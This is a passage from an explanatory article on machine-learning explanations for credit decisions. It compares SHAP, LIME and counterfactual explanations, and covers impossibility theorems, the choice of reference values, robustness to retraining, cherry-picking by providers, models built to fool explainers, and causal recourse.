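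For one selected household, they calculated SHAP values separately for each model. The two lists of the five most important features shared only one feature, the percentage of Second World War veterans. Neither list explains why the household received a letter, because a high probability of donating might have made up for a small expected gift, or the reverse.

The search found six counterfactuals for the decision, one with three features and five with four features each. All six included the household's average past gift, which had a negative SHAP value in the model of the donation amount. Whether a man in the household was a veteran was among the most important features, but it appeared in none of the counterfactuals.

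The researchers attribute the negative value to averaging, as in the third small model. If a feature lowers the prediction a lot in one combination and raises it slightly in several others, its average can be negative even though it supports the decision in the actual case. Alternatively, the average gift may have supported the decision by raising the probability of donating. The decision depends on that probability as well as the donation amount, but the negative value is for the amount alone. SHAP values for the expected donation or for the decision would have distinguished the two explanations, but the researchers did not report them for this household.

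### Conflicting results for average importance

Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues compared SHAP with four counterfactual algorithms in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). Three were versions of DiCE. One searched at random, one used a genetic algorithm, and one searched real training cases. The fourth, Alibi-CFRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for successful attempts. The researchers used all four to explain boosted-tree models trained on Adult and German Credit, and requested five counterfactuals per case from each.

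Yuan and colleagues concluded that the counterfactuals mostly did not change the features that SHAP ranked as most important. They based this on two cases per dataset, one close to the average and one far from it, and their results only partly support it.

On Adult, SHAP's strongest feature in favour of a high income was weekly working hours. For the typical person, working hours changed in only 4 of the 15 counterfactuals, while capital gains changed in 14. For the unusual person, working hours changed in 15 of 20, but two of those changes were only from 70 hours to 69. On German Credit, the typical applicant's strongest feature was credit history, which changed in 8 of 19 counterfactuals. SHAP also ranked the purpose of the loan highly, but the researchers had set the algorithms not to change it, so its absence from the counterfactuals is little evidence about the model.

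Results from random forests, which combine many decision trees trained on random samples of the data, suggest the opposite. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) compared each feature's average permutation importance, which is the accuracy a model loses when the feature's values are shuffled among the cases, with the average size of the change that counterfactuals made to the feature. They describe the two measures as very similar on all eight of their datasets, with counterfactuals changing important features a lot and mostly leaving unimportant ones as they were. Where the measures differed, the reason was often a restriction on the search, such as a rule that a person's age group could only increase.

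They show this agreement in charts for four of the datasets but give no correlation. The agreement is plausible for their method because their search finds the exact nearest counterfactual. It changes a feature only when that helps, and changing a feature that few trees use rarely helps. The heuristic searches that Yuan and colleagues tested do make changes that don't help, and two of the four searches altered more than ten features on average.

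The agreement also concerns averages over many cases. A feature can rank first in both averages and still be unable to change a particular applicant's decision. Mothilal's team tested whether features could change the decision in individual cases. Permutation importance can therefore help a developer guess which features counterfactuals will tend to change, but it doesn't show what would have changed a particular applicant's result.

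### What importance numbers cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that the problem is more serious than the small models suggest. A user who wants to know whether slightly raising a feature would raise the score might use a rule that turns the importance numbers into a yes or no answer. The rule's sensitivity is how often it answers yes when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is how often it answers no when the correct answer is no. Someone who ignores the numbers and answers yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1.

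The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The importance numbers add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the reference cases.
- If the model is a sum of terms with one feature each, a feature's number depends only on its own term.
- The possible models are flexible enough to have any shape near the case and bend as required elsewhere.

SHAP meets the first two assumptions, and neural networks easily meet the third. Under these assumptions, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity of any rule sum to at most 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's feature scores need not sum to the total the theorem requires.

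The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but have the same importance numbers. In a sum of one-feature terms $g_j$, the first two assumptions give feature $j$ the number

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\,[g_j(X_j)],$$

where the second term is the average over the reference cases. Changing $g_j$ far from the applicant alters that average without altering anything near her.

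For example, suppose an applicant earns £40,000 and the reference applicants earn £20,000 and £60,000. Two models each give her a score of 1 and both reference applicants a score of 0, so her income has an importance of 1 in each model. The first model's score peaks at £45,000 and the second's at £35,000, so a small rise in income would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second. A rule that uses only the importance to predict whether a small rise would raise her score must treat both models alike. If it predicts yes with probability $q$, its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$.

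The theorem does not rule out useful importance numbers for simpler models. A linear score cannot have a peak, so we can work out which way an applicant's score would move as a feature changes from the sign of its contribution and whether she is above or below the reference value. The theorem also describes the worst case, and importance numbers may be more reliable for the models that developers actually train. It applies only to rules that use the importance numbers alone. Bilodeau and co-authors point out that a user with a definite question can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs, which is how a counterfactual search works.

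### Explanations that are both useful and stable

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves a second theorem that also limits counterfactuals. It concerns explanations that give one number per feature, treated as a direction in which to move. For some models, no method of producing these explanations can both provide recourse and be robust. Providing recourse means that if a person can reach a better decision with a change of limited size, moving in the direction of the explanation leads to one. Being robust means that the explanation varies continuously, so nearly identical people get nearly identical numbers.

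The idea of the proof can be shown with one feature, the amount an applicant asks to borrow. Suppose a lender grants loans below £10,000 under a quick scheme and loans above £20,000 against a house, but refuses everything in between. Applicants can change their request by up to £6,000. Someone who asks for £12,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the number in her explanation must be negative, while the number for someone who asks for £18,000 must be positive because he can succeed only by asking for more. If the number varies continuously with the amount, it is zero somewhere between the two. An applicant who asks for that amount could also get a loan by changing her request, but her explanation doesn't show whether to ask for more or less.

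The theorem also applies to counterfactuals, because the difference between the new input and the original is a list of one number per feature. A nearest-input search has the first property but not the second, because a small change in the input can reverse its advice. Someone who asked for £14,900 would be advised to ask for less, and someone who asked for £15,100 to ask for more.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's limit. An explanation can offer more than one option, so that the lender shows both directions to applicants near the middle. A method can also be both useful and stable on models where applicants have no such choice of direction. In the eight-feature loan model, for example, the same direction lowers every applicant's score, so an explanation based on the weights is both.

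### Counting how often counterfactuals change a feature

If importance numbers are a poor guide to the decision, researchers can try to derive better ones from counterfactuals. The simplest method is to generate several counterfactuals for a case and calculate the share in which each feature changes. Mothilal and colleagues did this with DiCE and with Wachter's method, averaging over different numbers of counterfactuals.

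The resulting rankings agreed with those from LIME and SHAP on LendingClub, where the loan grade dominates. On German Credit, the correlation between DiCE's ranking and either LIME's or SHAP's was below 0.25, and sometimes negative. DiCE ranked the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant supports first and second in 98% of cases, while LIME ranked them 13th and 18th on average.

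Some of this disagreement arises because DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, which spreads the changes over more features as more counterfactuals are requested. On German Credit, the importance scores based on Wachter's method agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with the scores based on DiCE. A count of changes therefore depends partly on the method used to generate the counterfactuals.

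Counting can produce an odd ranking even when the list of counterfactuals is complete. The table shows the result of counting for the refused applicant's three irreducible sets. In the last column, the features in each set split one point equally, and each feature's score is its average over the three sets, so the scores add up to 1.

| Feature | Shapley value of the score | Share of counterfactuals | Points per feature |
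|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 2.0 | 3/3 | 0.36 |
| Low income | 1.2 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Short credit history | 0.7 | 2/3 | 0.19 |
| Card utilisation | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| Debt ratio | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| Recent enquiries | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| Years in job | -0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | -0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Credit history ranks above income in both of the last two columns, although income contributes more to the score and belongs to the shortest counterfactual. Once the loan amount has changed, changing income is enough to flip the decision, so income appears in only one set. Changing credit history instead is not enough without another change, and credit history appears in two sets because different features can provide that change.

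### Shapley values within a counterfactual

A method called CounterShapley calculates Shapley values between the original case and one counterfactual at a time, so only the changed features are included. For the applicant's shortest counterfactual, it assigns 2.0 to the loan amount and 1.2 to income, which add up to the 3.2-point fall in her score. With only two changed features, the calculation needs four scores and no sampling.

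The user learns which features have to change together and how much of the fall in the score comes from each. A smaller contribution does not make a change less necessary. Her income contributes less than her loan amount, but the lender would still refuse her if either one stayed the same. The numbers also describe only the chosen counterfactual, so a different one would give a different list.

In 2022, Emanuele Albini and co-workers proposed using several counterfactuals, instead of the training data, as SHAP's reference cases. The importance scores then measure the difference between the applicant and similar people who got the other decision. A feature gets a score of zero if its value is the same in the applicant's case and in every counterfactual.

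In 2023, Albini and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the decision, using counterfactuals as the reference cases. They proved that these values equal the points in the last column of the table whenever every counterfactual is irreducible. This equality holds for any model and any way of finding the counterfactuals.

An irreducible counterfactual with $c$ changed features flips the decision only if all $c$ changes are made. Restoring any one of these features to its original value therefore brings back the original decision, and restoring more makes no further difference. In each order of restoring features, the changed feature that comes first gets all the credit. Each changed feature comes first equally often, so each gets $1/c$. Averaging over several counterfactuals gives the points.

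The condition matters because many methods change features unnecessarily. Albini and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is yes when $x_1$ is present together with either $x_2$ or both $x_3$ and $x_4$. A counterfactual removes all four, along with an irrelevant fifth feature. Counting gives each of the five a score of $1/5$. SHAP gives them $7/12$, $3/12$, $1/12$, $1/12$ and 0, so its scores identify the irrelevant feature. The paper lists $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3,x_4\}$ as the irreducible changes, but these are the minimal sets whose presence keeps the output at yes. The irreducible changes are $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2,x_3\}$ and $\{x_2,x_4\}$.

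Experiments on three datasets confirmed that unnecessary changes distort the counts. The researchers used 100 nearby real cases with the other decision as counterfactuals, then removed the unnecessary changes from each. They compared the feature rankings before and after using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For rankings based on counting, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 across the datasets, so on some data the two rankings were almost unrelated. For rankings based on SHAP, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.84.

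The versions of SHAP performed about equally well on necessity and sufficiency, so the experiments give less support to the idea that counterfactual reference cases make SHAP's top features better at changing decisions. The largest difference between the versions was in how realistic the suggested changes were on one dataset.

### The small models again

The three small models are a stricter test of these replies because all their counterfactuals are known. Each cell gives the numbers for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.

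| Method | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the decision, usual reference | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Share of counterfactuals | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| SHAP of the decision, counterfactuals as reference | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Both methods based on counterfactuals correct the scores for the third model, where $x_3$ now counts as much as the other features. SHAP still gives the first two models the same scores, because one counterfactual with two features and two counterfactuals with one feature each have the same average. Counting how often each feature appears in the counterfactuals gives them different scores, but this fails in larger cases. Suppose one applicant could get a loan by changing either income and savings or debt and loan amount, and another by changing either income and debt or savings and loan amount.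 Each feature appears in half the counterfactuals for both applicants, so an applicant who saw only these numbers could not tell which two changes to make together.

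## How far does each explanation depend on choices the user does not see?

The refused applicant's importance numbers and irreducible sets both come from comparing her with a reference applicant chosen by the lender. A different choice can change both, even if the model and her application stay the same. Suppose the lender instead compares her with approved applicants who also asked for £20,000. They typically earn £58,000 and otherwise match the old reference applicant, so they score -1.4. The importance of her loan amount falls from 2.0 to 0, because it now equals the reference value. The importance of her income rises from 1.2 to 3.6, because it is £30,000 below the reference value. Replacing her income alone would lower her score to -0.6 and get her the loan. {Income} becomes her only irreducible set, because replacing all the other features that count against her would lower her score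 by only 1.65, which is not enough to get her the loan.

A nearest-input search needs no reference value, but its result depends on the distance measure instead.

### The Lending Club loans

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar shift in real loan data. They took 71,938 Lending Club loans, all with 13% annual interest and a three-year term, and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them to predict default. Its 12 features were:

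- the loan amount and the monthly instalment
- annual income and the ratio of debt to income
- the balance on revolving credit, such as cards, and the share of the limit in use
- recent missed payments, derogatory public records, open credit lines and length of credit history
- the upper and lower ends of the borrower's range on the FICO credit score.

They examined four loans that their simulated lender refused at its 23% threshold. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature for all four. Loans 1 and 4, described earlier, have six and fifteen counterfactuals when features are set to their averages. The applicant for Loan 1 requested $28,000, which is $16,122 above the average.

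The numbers six and fifteen exaggerate the difference because some features overlap. At a fixed interest rate and term, the loan amount determines the instalment, and the two ends of the credit score range move together, but the search treated all four as separate features. Eleven of Loan 4's fifteen counterfactuals change only one end of the score range, along with one other feature. If each overlapping pair counted as one feature, Loan 1 would have four counterfactuals and Loan 4 would have three, one each for the loan, the income and the credit score.

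The researchers then replaced the averages with values typical of similar approved applicants. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression to predict it from the other 11 features, using data from applicants the system would approve.

| | Loan 1 | Loan 2 | Loan 3 | Loan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount compared with average | +$16,122 | +$15,722 | +$6,672 | +$12,372 |
| Loan amount compared with prediction | +$123 | +$79 | -$13 | +$1 |
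| Income compared with average | -$9,065 | -$9,065 | -$27,065 | -$15,065 |
| Income compared with prediction | -$32,568 | -$85,302 | -$29,903 | -$32,926 |

With the predicted values, the loan amount no longer appeared in any counterfactual. Low income became the only explanation for Loans 1, 2 and 4, while Loan 3 had two further explanations of three features each. The effect of some features also reversed. For example, the applicant for Loan 4 had one more credit line than average, which counted against him, but one fewer than the regression predicted, which counted in his favor.

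Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that the loan amounts were common among similar applicants. Their regression gives little support for this, because one of its predictors was the instalment, which predicts the loan amount almost exactly. The regression would therefore have predicted even an unusual amount closely. No other feature predicts income as closely, so the larger income gaps are better evidence.

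One recommendation is to choose the reference that an applicant is compared with to suit the user. An average may be adequate for an investor who wants to know why a loan is a bad risk. But a short credit history is normal for a 20-year-old borrowing for tuition, so she learns more from a comparison with other students.

### Reference values in importance methods

Importance methods for neural networks also depend on choices the user does not see. For example, integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to the actual case and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline can reverse the sign of most features' scores, for the same model and input. Because different baselines correspond to different questions, they consider this a failure only when a researcher leaves the baseline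 unstated or presents the result as the only correct one.

A feature whose value matches the baseline gets no importance, which can hide the main evidence. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, disease can appear as missing pressure, recorded as low values. The usual baseline, a black image, also consists of low values, so the diseased region receives almost no importance. Geiger and colleagues instead generate a healthy version of the patient's own image and use this counterfactual as the baseline. This baseline gave more accurate results than the standard ones on three medical datasets.

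SHAP usually averages over many reference cases (background data), but someone still has to choose how to fill in absent features. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. The versions replace an absent feature with zero, the mean, a random value within its range, a value from real cases, or a value from counterfactuals. They fell into groups that ranked features similarly, and the zero baseline agreed poorly with the versions based on real data.

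The choice of how to fill in absent features matters more when features are correlated. Suppose the score equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ always has the same value as $x_1$. If the method fills in absent features without regard to those present, $x_1$ gets all the importance and $x_2$ gets none. If it fills them in from cases that match on the features present, knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$, and each gets half. "The Shapley value" of a feature is therefore, as Sarpong and Commey put it, underdetermined unless the researcher specifies how absent features are filled in.

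*RelShap* (2026) considers the effect of the choice of background data negligible when the background and training data have the same distribution, but notes that heavily skewed or manipulated data can substantially distort SHAP's results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background samples can also change the explanation from one run to the next. This variation adds to the sampling error that reordered the Facebook user's top three pages.

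### Short explanations and impossible people

Sun and colleagues imagine a 21-year-old whose loan application fails. One possible counterfactual is that he would have got the loan with a credit history of 15 years instead of three. This changes only one feature and correctly describes the model, but his credit history would have had to start when he was six.

The shortest counterfactual for Loan 1 has a similar defect. It lowers the loan from $28,000 to $11,878 but leaves the monthly instalment at $943. At 13% over three years, the instalment on $11,878 would be about $400.

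Short explanations are prone to this because replacing a feature's value has a larger effect when the reference value is further away. In the eight-feature loan model, changing the loan amount alone would flip the decision if the reference loan were £5,000 instead of £10,000. Albini and colleagues describe a conflict between explanations that are "true to the model", which tend to be sparser, and those that are "true to the data", which tend to be more plausible.

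Sun and colleagues propose several ways to choose better references. The cluster-based method groups the cases that received the other decision and uses the centre of the group nearest to the person as the reference. Because there are only a few centres, an expert can check them all in advance. The flexible method moves a reference slightly further from the threshold so that fewer features have to change. For decision trees, Sun and colleagues use the leaves as references. The table shows their explanations for one borrower in the FICO data.

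| Reference | External risk score | Satisfactory accounts | Revolving balance, % of limit | Accounts never late, % | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (borrower's own values) | 69 | 10 | 117 | 90 | |
| Population average | 72.65 | 21.47 | 22.39 | unchanged | 3 |
| Nearest cluster | 81 | 26 | 12 | unchanged | 3 |
| Flexible | 78 | unchanged | 9 | unchanged | 2 |
| Tree | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 100 | 1 |

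The tree's explanation is the shortest, with only one change, but the tree is a separate model, so its explanation does not explain another model's decision. The change is also hard to act on, since the borrower cannot undo a late payment.

Across seven datasets, the cluster-based references generally produced explanations closer to the original cases. On COMPAS, Diabetes and German Credit, these explanations sometimes also needed fewer changes than those based on a single average reference. To measure plausibility, the researchers estimated how common each new input would be among cases with the other decision. The cluster-based explanations also scored better on this measure, most clearly on Adult, German Credit and Diabetes.

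In a tree, if every leaf with the other decision contains at least $S$ of the $N$ training cases in that class, each explanation is guaranteed to lead to a group containing at least a share $S/N$ of those cases. For other models, the program can keep replacing features after the decision has flipped until the new input is sufficiently common. This makes the explanation longer, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when to stop is hard. They also note that causal links between features can make some combinations impossible.

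Importance methods can also rely on unrealistic cases. SHAP runs the model on mixtures of actual and reference values, which can include a 21-year-old with 15 years of credit. A user can see that a counterfactual describing such a person is absurd, but an importance list shows only averages computed from the model's scores.

### Setbacks and retrained models

Other facts may change while a person acts on a counterfactual. Suppose the refused applicant asks for £10,000 and raises her income to £38,000, which should bring her score to -0.2. If she spends her savings down to the reference level in the meantime, her score is 0.25 and the lender refuses her again, although savings appeared in none of her counterfactuals.

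Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) studied such setbacks in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*. They separate the features the person should change from those she should keep, and specify how far each feature might plausibly change to her disadvantage. A counterfactual counts as robust if she can still reach the other decision with little extra effort after a setback.

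On five datasets, ordinary counterfactuals were often not robust. Setbacks made some take far more effort than expected and others impossible, even when the researchers drew the setbacks at random instead of choosing the worst case. Adding a penalty for fragility to the search produced robust counterfactuals fairly easily. Protecting the features that change was much more reliable, and took less computation, than protecting the ones that stay the same. This is a drawback of shorter counterfactuals, which leave more features to keep steady.

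For a linear model, a program needs to check only the worst combination of setbacks. Virgolin and Fracaros show that this check is not always enough for other models, because a flexible model can grant the loan at one point and refuse it at another arbitrarily close by. Practical methods therefore test a sample of possible setbacks.

Whether a counterfactual works can also depend on random choices made in training the model. Forel and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees, found the exact nearest counterfactuals, and then trained a second forest on the same data, changing only those random choices. The share of counterfactuals that also worked on the second forest ranged from 17% on Spambase, a dataset of emails, to 92% on COMPAS. It was below half on five of the eight datasets.

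The nearest counterfactual is fragile because it stops as soon as the decision flips, when only about half the trees vote for the new outcome. Let $p$ be the probability that a newly trained tree votes for that outcome at the new input. Of $N$ trees, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution,

$$\text{votes}\sim\mathrm{Bin}(N,p).$$

If $p$ is ½ and $N$ is odd, the new forest accepts the counterfactual half the time, however many trees it has. The remedy is to require a larger majority in the first forest. For 100 trees and a 90% chance of surviving retraining, the formula gives 57 votes. This worked on every dataset except Spambase, which needed an extra safety margin, and it usually moved the counterfactuals only slightly further from the original cases.

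Forcing counterfactuals to resemble the training data moved them further from the original input without making them reliably robust, so a realistic explanation may still fail after retraining. Counterfactuals tended to be both short and robust on datasets with a few dominant features, but not on datasets with many important continuous features.

Retraining also alters importance numbers, but a small change in the model usually has less serious consequences there, only because an importance list doesn't specify how to get a new decision. Suppose retraining lowers the weight on loan amount from 0.2 to 0.19 per £1,000, while the reference applicant still scores -1.0. The importance of the loan amount falls from 2.0 to 1.9, which hardly affects the explanation. The advice to ask for £5,000 now fails, because it leaves the applicant at 0.05. The set {loan amount, income} still works, because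 moving both features to their reference values leaves her at -0.2.

### Choosing which counterfactual to show

The refused applicant has three irreducible sets but may see only one, so the lender can choose a set that includes her income or one that leaves it out. An importance list averages over these alternatives, so she can't see them individually.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of selective disclosure. A lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes, but it chose the longer one to conceal the role of gender.

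Their definition starts with all the explanations that the provider's procedure could produce for a case $x$:

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x):\;f\in\mathcal{F},\;A\in\mathcal{A}\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models under consideration, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of explanation methods, and $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ gives for model $f$. A utility function ranks the explanations, for instance by how few features they change, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider shows it even though another ranks higher.

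The definition depends on the provider's real procedure, but an auditor can see only the stated one. A provider can look at the explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the one it wants. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman in a temporary job who earns €25,000. One of five possible explanations changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. It alters two features, the fewest of the five. Another keeps her gender the same but changes her income to €26,000, her age to 31 and her job to a permanent one. This second explanation is slightly closer to her original profile on a scaled distance measure (1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first). A provider that prefers it can therefore cite distance as its criterion, and the choice looks legitimate.

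One experiment used a random forest trained on the Adult data to test how much an auditor could detect. The provider ran DiCE's random search with ten different seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|
| Full procedure, with distance as the stated criterion | Discrepancies within the first 10 cases |
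| Full procedure, with fewest changes as the stated criterion | No discrepancy in 10 cases, 8 in 100 |
| Code without fixed seeds | Differences too small to separate from random variation |
| Explanations only | Almost nothing in practice |

If 8 in 100 cases would reveal a problem, an auditor who checks ten at random has about a 43% chance of finding none. Concealment is easier when explanations are compared by the number of features they change, because many of them tie.

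Without fixed random seeds, the effect of cherry-picking is hard to distinguish from chance. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of searches, in which one search could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average. DiCE's random search stops at the first success, so a restriction can keep it from making useless changes. An auditor who expects cherry-picked explanations to be longer or more distant will therefore often be wrong.

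An auditor who sees only the explanations can sometimes prove that the provider did not use the procedure it claims. Suppose a provider claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that a high income helps men and harms women. A linear model cannot produce that pattern unless it includes a term combining income and gender.

Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose their settings, random seeds and computing limits, and that each industry agree on a procedure before anyone generates explanations. Reproducing an explanation shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not what else the provider tried and left out.

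A well-meaning lender would exclude counterfactuals that change an applicant's sex, because she can't use them as advice, but excluding them also hides discrimination. If the lender openly states the restriction, it is not cherry-picking under the definition above, but the applicant still doesn't learn that her sex mattered.

A lender can also influence a feature-importance explanation by choosing the reference value that each feature is compared with. If it compares a woman only with other women, her sex matches the reference value and gets an importance of zero, even in a linear model that penalises women. Comparing her with men would reveal the penalty.

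### Models built to mislead

A provider can also design the model itself to produce misleading explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate in real cases while LIME and SHAP make it look unbiased. Both methods run the model on altered copies of a person's data, many of which look unlike real data. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these copies and applies an unbiased rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants.

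In 2021 Slack and co-workers found that counterfactual methods can also be manipulated. They trained models whose counterfactuals appeared to require similar effort from different groups. After a small change to the input, however, the search found a much easier way for one group to get the favourable decision. The attack exploits search methods that improve an input step by step and can reach different answers from nearby starting points.

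One defence against the attack on SHAP is to fill in absent features from similar real cases, which would make the altered copies harder for the model to detect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note, however, that the necessary probabilities are hard to estimate when there are many features. For the attack on counterfactuals, an exact search like that of Forel and colleagues would not get stuck on a distant answer, but it can take too long for large models.

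Researchers have also looked for signs of manipulation in simple models that imitate a complex one. One test compares how accurately the simple model reproduces the complex model's decisions for different groups. A large difference may indicate that somebody has made the complex model look fairer than it is, but even without manipulation, a simple model is rarely equally accurate for every group. Hinns and colleagues report that no known test can rule out such manipulation completely.

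A provider can mislead users more easily with counterfactuals, because it can choose which true ones to show without changing the model. With a complete importance list and a fixed reference, the provider has no such choice and must change the reference data, shorten the list or tamper with the model to mislead users.

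## Which explanation serves a refused applicant, a regulator or a developer?

Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant the four features that counted most against her: loan amount, income, credit history and card utilisation. She needs the full £20,000, so she brings everything else to the reference applicant's values, including her debt ratio and recent enquiries, which weren't on the list. Her score falls from 3.0 to 0.15, and the lender refuses her again. She could not have foreseen this from the list, because it does not include her margin.

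Of the 15 ways to bring one or more of the four features to the reference value, only five would get her the loan. All five change the loan amount, together with either income or both credit history and card utilisation.

The counterfactual {loan amount, income} would have saved her the wasted effort, because it names a combination that works. But it leaves out other combinations, such as asking for £10,000 and improving her credit history and card utilisation, which would suit her better if her salary is fixed. The reference values also overstate what she has to do. If she asks for £10,000, an income of £36,400 is enough, but the reference applicant earns £38,000.

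### Justifying a refusal and reversing it

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these "principal reasons" with counterfactuals. Both disclose a few features and withhold the rest. Principal reasons are meant to justify the decision, on the view that a person deserves to know what dominated it, while counterfactuals are meant to help the applicant get a different decision next time.

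An explanation that shows an applicant what to change may do a poor job of justifying the refusal. The set {loan amount, credit history, card utilisation} is a correct counterfactual for the refused applicant, but it leaves out her income, which counted against her more than any feature except the loan amount. Barocas and colleagues are more concerned about features that nobody can change. A search for the easiest changes could conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and the applicant might then believe that the outcome was under her control. If the explanation is meant to justify the refusal, she may most need to see the features that are hardest to change.

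### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

A counterfactual gives feature values to reach, but one action can change several features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to raise his income also resets his length of employment, so he may reach the recommended income and still be refused. If he waits for a pay rise instead, both features improve, and he may need a smaller rise than the explanation indicated.

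The refused applicant could make the same mistake. If she asks for £10,000 and changes jobs to earn £38,000, she loses the 0.4-point reduction in her score that came from her years in the old job. Even with the reference applicant's length of employment, she would score 0.2 and the lender would refuse her. None of her counterfactuals showed this risk, or the risk of spending her savings.

The "nearest" change also has little to do with her circumstances. In the nearest-input example, the smaller loan was at distance 3 and the higher income at distance 5 because each distance was scaled by how much that feature varied in the data. Suppose a second lender uses the same model, but incomes vary twice as much among its customers. The higher income is now at distance 2.5, so the advice switches from borrowing less to earning more. Neither lender has measured how much money, effort or time either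 change would take her. These amounts differ between people, so a scale that works better for the average applicant could still be wrong for her.

Some recommendations make sense only if the applicant cares about nothing but the loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who wants to move to a job with better health insurance but is told he needs a longer record with his current employer. Staying would help him get credit but may be worse for him overall. A higher income would help him in many other ways, so he might reasonably prefer that change even if a different one were closer.

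Three properties of the model matter as well:

- Stability. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, and the applicant may need months to make the changes. Wachter and her co-authors argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must honour even if it has replaced the model in the meantime.
- Monotonicity, which means that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the result worse. A model without it might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Someone who overshoots the target would then lose the benefit.
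- A yes-or-no outcome. Real lenders also set an interest rate. A counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan is useless to a borrower who would accept only a cheap one, and she may not realise that a different set of changes leads there.

A lender could meet some of these objections by learning more about the applicant, such as whether she has a new baby or plans to study. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. The extra information would also give the lender more scope to pick the explanation that suits its own interests, which is close to the cherry-picking described earlier.

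Another answer is to give her several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let her choose. The difficulty is that precise answers reveal the model. In a linear model with a margin of $m$, suppose the lender states for each feature the change $\delta_j$ that would be just enough to reach the threshold if nothing else changed. Then

$$w_j\,\delta_j=-m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_j}{m}=-\frac{1}{\delta_j}.$$

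Eight such statements determine the relative weights of all eight features, and the applicant could use those weights to predict the lender's decision on any other application. Firms that regard their models as trade secrets, or expect applicants to game them, therefore have a reason to restrict such tools.

Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest a duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, and research on the steps that earlier applicants took successfully. Their objections weaken the claim that a computer can produce useful advice without human judgements about people's lives. But the objections do not establish that a list of reasons gives better advice, and several apply to both kinds of explanation. If the model is non-monotonic, for example, an applicant who sees only "length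 of employment" does not know whether hers was too short or too long.

### Recourse when features affect one another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, accept the criticism about actions and try to repair it with causal models. In their main example, a bank grants a loan when

$$\text{salary}+5\times\text{savings}\ge\$225{,}000 .$$

A man with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000 under the bank's formula, salary plus five times savings, which leaves him $25,000 short. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in his position save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to his savings, and so adds $1+5\times0.3=2.5$ dollars to the total. He then needs a raise of only $10,000.

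To calculate this, Karimi and colleagues use a set of equations that state how each feature depends on others. The program works out what is particular to the person, inserts the action, and then recalculates everything that follows from it. If $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the features that directly influence feature $i$, and $f_i$ for the equation that links them, the new value is

$$x'_i=\begin{cases}x_i+\delta_i & \text{if the person changes feature } i \text{ directly,}\\[2pt] x_i+f_i(\mathrm{pa}'_i)-f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

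This gives the man savings of $25{,}000+0.3\times85{,}000-0.3\times75{,}000=28{,}000$ dollars. The $2,500 of his savings that did not come from the 30% rule does not change.

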